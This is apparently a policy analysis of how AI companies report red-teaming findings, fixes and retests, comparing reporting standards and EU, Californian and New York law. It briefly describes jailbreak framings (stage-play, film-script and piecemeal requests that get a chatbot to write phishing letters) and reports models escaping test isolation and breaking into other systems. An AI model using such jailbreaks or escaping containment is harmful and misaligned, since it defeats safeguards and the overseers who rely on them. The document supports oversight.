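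A company could supply all four without showing that a fix worked. The invented company might write that two testers spent 40 hours and met their goal of finding at least five flaws, that the company then trained the chatbot further and added a filter, and that the chatbot had already passed a standard test for toxic language. All of this could be true even if the chatbot still writes the letters. A company that ran a retest would have to report it as a later evaluation, but the minimum doesn't require a retest.

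Feffer and colleagues present their question bank as a starting point and leave scoring materials to future work. The questions are sensible, but there is no agreed way to tell a good answer from a poor one.

### Scoring reports on chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist with a scoring system. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its 28 criteria cover how a system card describes benchmark tests of whether a model knows enough to help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. They include how the test makers wrote and graded the questions, how human experts did on the same test, and what the developer concluded.

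A report gets 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each criterion. On the criterion about what a result would prove, it earns half a point by stating whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as evidence, justify them briefly, and disclose whether the developer set them before or after running the test. In the paper's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of an undergraduate science student, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems.

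STREAM is the most carefully developed scoring system among these proposals. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, had five people score two recent system cards with a near-final version, and then clarified the wording.

This standard for reporting capability tests barely covers fixes. One criterion requires the exact model version, and another requires a list of the mitigations active during testing. The list is needed because some reports give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. It also keeps readers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge. No criterion covers whether the safeguards withstand attack, because in a capability test they mostly interfere with the measurement.

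McCaslin and colleagues deliberately left red-teaming out of this first version. They expect many of the criteria to matter for red-teaming too, but warn that the list would not be enough for it.

STREAM's approach to sensitive details would also work well for reports on fixes. A developer loses no points for withholding such a detail if its report confirms that it gave the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for it. A company could handle the wording of a jailbreak in the same way. It would publish the success rates, and the outside body would confirm that it had seen the attack and that the published description was accurate.

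STREAM also requires a report to state how much time the developer allowed for interpreting its results before release, and to describe notable disagreements over what the results meant. Applied to fixes, the first requirement would show how long before launch the retest results arrived.

A report with full marks would not mean that the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test, provided it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. A standard for reporting fixes would have to work the same way, so a company that reported that 9 of 20 attacks still succeeded after its fix should score as well as one that found none.

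### Three system cards against the checklist

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score three system cards from spring 2025. They chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time. The number of applicable criteria varies because some apply only to certain kinds of test.

| Company and model | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
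|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies often left out different things. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three cards, and another eight were only partly met. For a virology test that all three companies used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but omitted the human experts' scores, which the other two included. Each company could therefore improve its card considerably by reporting the kinds of information a competitor already publishes.

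No card met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question from a test, full details of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or the evidence that would overturn the developer's conclusions. The last omission matters for residual risk because, if a company never specifies such evidence, outsiders can't show later that it ignored a warning it had agreed to heed.

One of the case studies shows how a test's format can hide a difference between two models. On the virology test, OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later published a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version the newer model did better, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 scoring 35%. A company measuring a fix could similarly miss a difference if its test were too easy or too hard.

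All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. As a precaution, two of them scored most tests separately before the group settled disagreements, and each company could object before publication. But people who hadn't written the criteria might agree less often. The three cards also came out before STREAM did, so their scores don't show whether the checklist has changed anyone's practice.

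### Which version a score belongs to

A before-and-after comparison needs scores from two identified versions of a model, which published results often don't provide. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that gathers scores from public sources and flags what is missing. They chose this over another form for developers to complete because people have seldom adopted such forms. They based the list of items on 52 papers about AI evaluation and refined the system through interviews with 12 practitioners.

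The software traces each score to the exact part of the test and the scoring rule behind it. It also reconciles names, since the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". This helps only when a changed system gets a new name, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not get one when it changed in August 2026.

The list includes an item called "mitigations & adaptations", but this seems to refer to adjustments made during an evaluation, not to repairs to a product. Reuel and colleagues also exclude from the card itself any mitigations adopted partway through a test run. They expect linked records, such as preregistered plans, to hold that information.

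Their survey of about 102,000 results shows how far published scores are from supporting claims about fixes:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing.
- Where developers and outsiders had both reported results, outsiders' reports included these settings 16.6% of the time and developers' reports never did.
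- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result.
- Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

Some of the gaps may come from the databases the software uses, not from the original reports. Even so, the last figure suggests that a modest improvement from a developer's score before a fix to an outsider's score after it could easily be an ordinary difference between testers.

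### A pass mark for safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published alongside its leaderboard in July 2026, sets a requirement for the product rather than the report. Timm and colleagues require safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

FAR.AI describes the standard as a "shared floor" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A model that falls below it lacks defences that other developers already use in their products. The standard leaves out many attacks, so only failing it is strong evidence about a model's security.

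The proposal by Timm and colleagues is the only one here with a pass mark for safeguards, and outsiders can apply it without the developer's permission. Its weakness as an acceptance criterion is that the mark depends on what the better developers already do, not on how much harm the remaining jailbreaks could cause. If the whole industry neglected some kind of attack, every model could pass. Timm and colleagues accept that a full argument for safety would need much deeper modelling of the risks, and chose a minimum because it is easier to define.

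A developer that fails the standard can use it to guide repairs. FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, putting independent filters on inputs and outputs, making the model prioritize more trusted instructions, and testing jailbreaks in combination as well as singly. The developer could then run the same attacks again.

FAR.AI also reports the conditions that such a retest would have to match. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. It lists how much reasoning each model did before answering, since more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. All the attacks were plain chat messages, so the results don't cover models that work as agents. A clean retest also wouldn't cover attacks that adapt to their target.

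The automatic judges are another source of error. FAR.AI had people label 600 attempts by hand and found that its judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. Suppose an attack truly works on 90% of requests. The expected score, using the formula for observed rates that Chouldechova and colleagues set out, is

$$0.764 \times 0.90 + 0.023 \times 0.10 \approx 0.69.$$

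FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only above 75%, so this attack would probably not count. The calculation assumes that the judges' misses are spread evenly, but they evidently cluster on certain attacks or requests. In biology the judges missed 33%, so with evenly spread misses even a perfect attack would score about 67%, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high. A standard for reporting fixes should require reports to include error rates like these.

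Government testers have also worked on evaluating safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The institute argues that clear problem statements and tests have sped up progress in many parts of machine learning and could do the same for safeguards. In its post *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, it says it wants to improve other organisations' ability to run these evaluations as well as its own.

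These principles guide the people who do the testing, so a company could follow them closely and still publish only one sentence. They also don't set a common standard for judging safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations to address this. Developers have probably put more work into safeguards for biology than for any other area, so agreement on other kinds of harm is unlikely to be further along.

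### Connecting a mitigation to a risk

Readers can't judge a fix without knowing what it was supposed to fix, and large companies often don't name the risks. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, although experts in a companion survey assigned such developers some of the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks.

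A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it in public, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. The sample also excludes several developers of the most capable models because they were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it. But Saeri and colleagues propose that companies state which AI risks they face and which mitigations address each one, and this remedy suits red-teaming reports too.

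In the invented case, "We use content filters, staff training and account monitoring" only lists mitigations. "We added an output filter because testers obtained fraudulent bank letters in 14 of 20 attempts" connects a mitigation to a finding, so a reader can ask whether the filter stopped the letters.

Shared names for mitigations would make such statements easier to compare. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts its 831 mitigations into four broad categories and 23 narrower ones. Its entry for testing and auditing includes red-teaming, which makes sense in a catalogue of everything an organisation can do about risk. But a company that listed red-teaming as a mitigation in a system card could mislead readers, because it would be describing how it looks for flaws without saying what it did about those it found.

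The same connection is often missing when something goes wrong after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for clearer links between reports of serious incidents and concrete measures to treat the risk. It also finds that most documentation frameworks are poorly adapted to particular fields.

In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA released ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They include using independent external auditors and starting or resuming work only when an organisation's leadership is satisfied after a structured risk assessment.

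This guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, so it does not apply to most of what red teams find. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a "control incident". A jailbreak would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. A similar category for red-teaming would let a company report a serious flaw that it found and fixed before any attacker used it.

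Companies' safety policies are the natural place for an acceptance criterion, since they set out in advance how a company will test for severe risks and mitigate them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, twenty companies had signed the voluntary commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. So some companies will adopt a common practice without a law, though not always quickly. Readers still need the results to find out whether a company followed its policy.

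### What each proposal covers

The table compares the proposals at each step from a finding to an outside check. A dash means the proposal has no specific item for that step.

| Proposal | Finding | Fix | Retest | Judgement on what remains | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank (Feffer and colleagues) | Version, guardrails, testers, methods, access | Proposed measures and who is in charge | A plan for evaluating the measures | Threshold of acceptable risk, set before testing | Who may see the reports, and why details are missing |
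| Four-item minimum (Feffer and colleagues) | Resources used; success against goals | Steps taken | Only if the company ran one | — | — |
| STREAM | Benchmark tests in chemistry and biology only | Which mitigations were active | — | Conclusions about risk, and what would overturn them | Independent body vouches for withheld details |
| Evaluation Cards | Test, settings, scoring rule, model identity | One item, probably about changes during a test | — | — | Label for who reported each score |
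| Minimal Standard | Set list of jailbreak techniques | Known defences | — | Pass mark for the listed attacks | FAR.AI runs the tests |
| Proposal by Saeri and colleagues | Risks the company faces | Mitigations that address each risk | — | — | — |

The proposed standards require almost no reporting on retests. Feffer and colleagues come closest, but even they would accept a plan instead of results. A developer could follow every one of these proposals without publishing the two numbers readers need most, the success rates of the same attacks before and after the fix.

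McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to satisfy many of their reporting criteria, and a record of one fix could be about as short.

### One finding, fully reported

A complete record of the invented company's bank-letter finding might look like this. The figures are invented, and the three attacks are the stage play, the film script and the request for one paragraph at a time.

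| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot writes a letter that impersonates a bank and asks for a password |
| Version tested | 2.3, with all the product's filters on |
| Success before the fix | Play 14 of 20; film 13 of 20; paragraphs 12 of 20 |
| Limit, set before any fix | 50 letters a month from an expected 10,000 requests, or 0.5% |
| First fix (version 2.4) | Training on several hundred theatrical requests; filter that blocks complete letters |
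| Retest of 2.4 | Play 0 of 20; film 1 of 20; paragraphs 9 of 20. Above the limit |
| Second fix (version 2.5) | Filter that reads the whole conversation |
| Retest of 2.5 | 0 of 1,000, in 40 groups of 25 similar requests |
| Ordinary requests refused | 4 of 200 on version 2.3; 11 of 200 on version 2.5 |
| Remaining risk | At most about 0.3% if the attempts are independent; about 1% if similar requests tend to succeed or fail together |
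| Decision and who made it | Head of product safety: release only to customers likely to send 1,000 such requests a month |
| Outside check | A testing firm with the exact inputs repeated the three attacks on 2.5: 0 of 60. It had two days and did not look for new attacks |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; voice requests |
| Withheld | Wording of the paragraph attack; the testing firm has it and confirms the description |

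The entry on remaining risk shows why the company did not release the chatbot to everyone after a clean retest. A 0.3% success rate would keep the company under its limit of 50 letters a month. But the 1,000 attempts came in groups of similar requests, and Kaur's correction for a correlation of 0.1 raises the bound to about 1%, or 100 letters. With 1,000 requests a month, 1% is about 10 letters. For a full release, the company would need a clean test of roughly 2,000 attempts in groups of the same size.

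A reader can disagree with almost any line of this record. A bank might think that 50 letters a month is far too many, or that a firm with two days and no mandate to look for new attacks is hardly an outside check. A competitor's customer might prefer a product that refuses fewer ordinary requests. If the company had written only that it had mitigated the problem, these readers would not have the details they need to object.

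A company would be most tempted to drop the entry for version 2.4, because it records a fix that failed and nobody outside the company is using that version by the time of publication. Without that entry, the record would show a single fix that reduced successful attacks from 14 in 20 to none in 1,000. Other developers would not learn that the paragraph attack still worked nearly half the time after the company trained the model on theatrical requests and filtered complete letters.

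## What laws and official codes require developers to report

A company that designs its own reports can leave out a fix that failed. The European Union and California now limit that freedom for developers of the most capable models. The EU has required these developers to document their safety work since August 2025 and has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow on 1 January 2027. All three concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so the invented company would not have to disclose its bank letters.

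The laws differ most in who gets to read the results. In the EU, developers send a detailed report confidentially to a regulator and publish at most a summary. In California, they publish a report and send the state only a few summaries and incident notices.

| Law | Who must report | What officials receive | What the public receives | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | A full report on each model; serious incidents | A summary, where necessary | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
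| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Summaries of the risks from internal use; critical incidents | A safety framework; a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 2027 | Incidents, within 72 hours | Information about safety protocols | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

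### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", the Act's term for red-teaming. Systemic risks are those that come with the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this most advanced class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

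According to Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, adversarial testing should happen especially before a model first goes on the market, and it may be internal or independent. A company could therefore satisfy the Act's wording by attacking its own model and filing the results.

The Act specifies little of what that file must contain. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted, provides more detail in a 40-page chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

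The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also notes Meta's absence. Article 55 still applies to companies that have not signed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must show compliance by other means.

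### A limit that the company sets for itself

Each signatory must write a framework that explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must always include criteria for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each one, the signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility of somebody getting around the safeguards.

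The company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and it must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Every update must come with a log of what changed and why, which would help when a criterion changes between reports, as Anthropic's did for novel weapons. If Anthropic uses the same criterion in its European framework, it must explain the change to officials.

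Each company still chooses its own limit. A signatory has to justify its tiers, and officials can challenge the justification, but the Code sets no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Two companies could both follow the Code while accepting very different levels of risk from the same kind of misuse.

### What officials learn about a fix

Before release, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. Several of the required items would help an official judge a fix:

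- The results of all evaluations relevant to understanding the risks, how the company scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.
- A comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do.
- Every safety mitigation, how it meets the requirement to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and its limitations.
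- A detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop holding.
- How the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

Signatories must now describe the evidence that would overturn their conclusions. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues scored in 2025 included it. Officials can also read the random samples to see whether the automatic judge labels harmful answers as harmless. Five samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

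The European Commission's Code also comes closer to requiring a retest than any of the voluntary proposals. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must add mitigations and then repeat the whole assessment before it proceeds. Its evaluations must cover how well the safeguards work under attack, and must be more thorough the more the decision to release depends on those safeguards. They must also consider whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguards.

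The report must include all relevant results, so it should include the failed ones. If the invented company had been a signatory and its failed fix, version 2.4, had concerned cyberattacks, the company would have had a hard time arguing that the result was irrelevant.

The retest requirement does not make the company run the same attacks before and after a fix, so an official may receive two sets of results that cannot be compared. A company that considered the risk acceptable all along does not have to do the second assessment. It could patch a jailbreak, call the patch an extra precaution, and report only the overall level of risk.

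### Rules on outside evaluators

The Code goes further than the Act in requiring tests by outsiders. A company that signs the Code must have qualified, independent evaluators test its model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search. The company must give the evaluators enough time, information and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

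After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again including the least protected version. It may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing, in court or by technical means such as closing an account. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless there is an exceptional reason, such as that publishing would materially increase the risk. Project Zero and many other security researchers allow 90 calendar days.

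These are better terms than most outside testers have had. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, so a nonprofit that attacks a product without an invitation, as FAR.AI did, can't count on the same protection. The publication rule concerns findings from testing, so it may not cover a review of a company's written argument, such as the METR review that Anthropic could have vetoed.

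The European Commission wrote in a workshop invitation that the AI Office was working with outside experts to develop requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has since said that the Commission sent companies guidance on how to carry out outside evaluations, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

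### What the European public can read

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary has to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level, so a statement that the company has mitigated a problem might well be enough. The company may also remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

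The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information in it. So a European official may know that an attack's success rate fell from 10% to 0% after a fix, while a bank about to buy the product knows only that a fix exists.

Once a case is open, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a short public description of every passage it wants removed. Officials can also overrule the company if the public interest in disclosure is stronger. These rules apply to documents in enforcement cases, so they don't help readers of an ordinary system card.

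### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on discussions with companies. It still considers such discussions "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, test models itself, require mitigations, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines.

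The implementing act gives the Commission broad rights to test models. The Commission can demand source code, model weights, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It can require a company to switch off logging that would reveal what officials tried. Companies must make sure that no technical restriction seriously hampers the evaluation. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case.

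The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU. Virkkunen said the requests on safety went to about ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get and how companies deal with outside safety recommendations. The second question is about what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Neither the requests nor the replies are public.

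If a reply is inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office may struggle to do this often. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

The first serious dispute concerns incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto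 Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Red-teaming before release is also testing, so if the lawyers are right, officials might not be entitled to the records of an exercise until the model goes on sale. If the company cancels the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, they might never be entitled to them. The Commission's reading would give officials more access, but only after an accident.

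In December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, enforcement has given officials more information, but very little of it has become public.

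### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

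A large developer must publish a framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it mitigates the risks, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether the mitigations work. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, although the company writes the promise and can change it if it publishes the reasons.

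The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, these reports summarise the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, outside evaluations and mitigation measures. The developer must summarise how far outsiders took part in the assessments, but it doesn't have to publish their findings, give an attack success rate, compare results before and after a fix, or describe a retest.

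A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This rule resembles Anthropic's policy for its Risk Reports, but it applies to every large developer and also covers transparency reports.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law exempts both from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents. The law's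 findings state that reporting helps the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". That seems optimistic for a problem that a company considers fixed, because the state has no routine way to examine the fix.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The criticism is largely fair, but SB 53 does protect whistleblowers and prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published claim is untrue can report it.

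The penalties are also small. For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

New York's RAISE Act builds on the Californian model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and issue annual reports. California has no equivalent. The New York reports could give the public information about safeguards from a source other than the developers' own publicity, but none exists yet because of the law's late start.

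### One report on the internal use of models

Companies often use a new model themselves long before customers can. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Under a three-month reporting schedule, six weeks of internal use could begin and end before California received a report. The EU's Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so it may also arrive after the internal use.

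In April 2026 Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a single report to meet the internal-use requirements of the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under their proposal, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a company would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that this use is safe.

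The report covers two threats: a model that misbehaves by itself, and an insider who abuses or steals it. For each threat, the company assesses what Maheshwari and colleagues call means, motive and opportunity. Harm requires all three. For example, a model that could hack into other systems has the means, but without network access it would lack the opportunity.

This structure suits an account of safeguards and residual risk because each safeguard has a specific purpose. A company that isolates a model from the internet can report that it has reduced opportunity, and an official can ask how the isolation was tested. As Seth and Sankarapu argue, tests are bad at ruling out hidden motives, so a careful company would probably base most of its case on means and opportunity. The residual risk would then be whatever remained after a model escaped its isolated environment, as OpenAI's models did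 when they reached Hugging Face.

The proposal would save companies from writing three versions of the same argument and make their reports easier for officials to compare. It would do less for everyone else, because Maheshwari and colleagues intend the indicators on insider threats mainly for confidential submission to regulators. That is sensible, since a dishonest employee could use them to learn what a company monitors, but the public version would contain the least information about the threat that outsiders are least able to study.

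### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can obtain company records even without a law on AI reporting. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating possible violations by the two companies and had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

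The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which gives it an unusual reason to look at whether problems were fixed. If a company tells customers it has mitigated a problem when its own retest found that the attack still worked half the time, an investigator with the company's internal emails could treat the claim as deception. A regulator who only checks a completed reporting template might never notice the discrepancy.

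This route operates only after the fact and covers only the companies that the agency chooses to investigate. The agency also generally keeps the documents confidential unless it brings a case. The route could even encourage vagueness, because investigators can disprove a precise success rate more easily than a statement like "we take safety seriously." California's duty to publish partly offsets this, since a large developer cannot avoid the risk by publishing nothing.

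### The Paris Call

International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test their models "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the declaration contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

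The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when it needs outside testing, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken the promise. The Paris Call adds almost nothing on testing for companies that have also signed the EU Code. Its alerts could be more useful, since Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

### Would OpenAI have had to report GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards?

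OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak and could not confirm that the final safeguards stopped it. If OpenAI had preferred not to disclose this when it released the model in April 2026, would any law or official code have required it to?

OpenAI would very probably have had to report the jailbreak to the EU's AI Office, because it has signed the Code, cyberattacks are among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the jailbreak was a relevant test result. OpenAI would also have had to describe the access it gave to outside evaluators, which should include the faulty configuration, and explain why it considered the risk acceptable when no outsider had confirmed the fix. The report was due by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if OpenAI sent an interim version first.

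However, the Code has no separate item for fixes that nobody outside the company has verified. A company that wanted to disclose little could report that the institute had tested several versions before release without saying which ones, and an official would have to ask. In April the AI Office could not yet have fined OpenAI for a poor answer. Since August it has been able to demand a working copy and repeat the six-hour attack itself. A configuration problem like the one the UK institute met would put OpenAI in breach if it seriously hampered the test.

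The European public might have learned nothing, because a high-level summary could have described the new safeguards without mentioning the failed check.

California's law was already in force, and it would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of the extent to which outsiders took part in its risk assessments. The sentence "The UK AI Security Institute tested our cybersecurity safeguards" might have met that requirement. If readers took it to mean that the institute had approved the final version, it could have been misleading, and the attorney general could have sued. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI could have argued that the sentence was literally true.

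The state's Office of Emergency Services probably would not have received a report of the jailbreak. The jailbreak came from a test and hurt nobody, so it doesn't fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident. It also concerned customers' use of the model rather than OpenAI's own use. New York's law did not yet apply.

The FTC's later request for documents on safeguards might have covered the most useful record, the result of any retest OpenAI ran itself. The agency could learn from that result whether the final version stopped the jailbreak. Customers would find out only if the agency took OpenAI to court or OpenAI published the result.

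The UK government knew about the problem because its institute had found it. But the institute tests models under a voluntary agreement and cannot delay a release or make a company supply a corrected version. The public's main source was a disclosure that OpenAI could probably have worded much more vaguely without breaking any of these laws.
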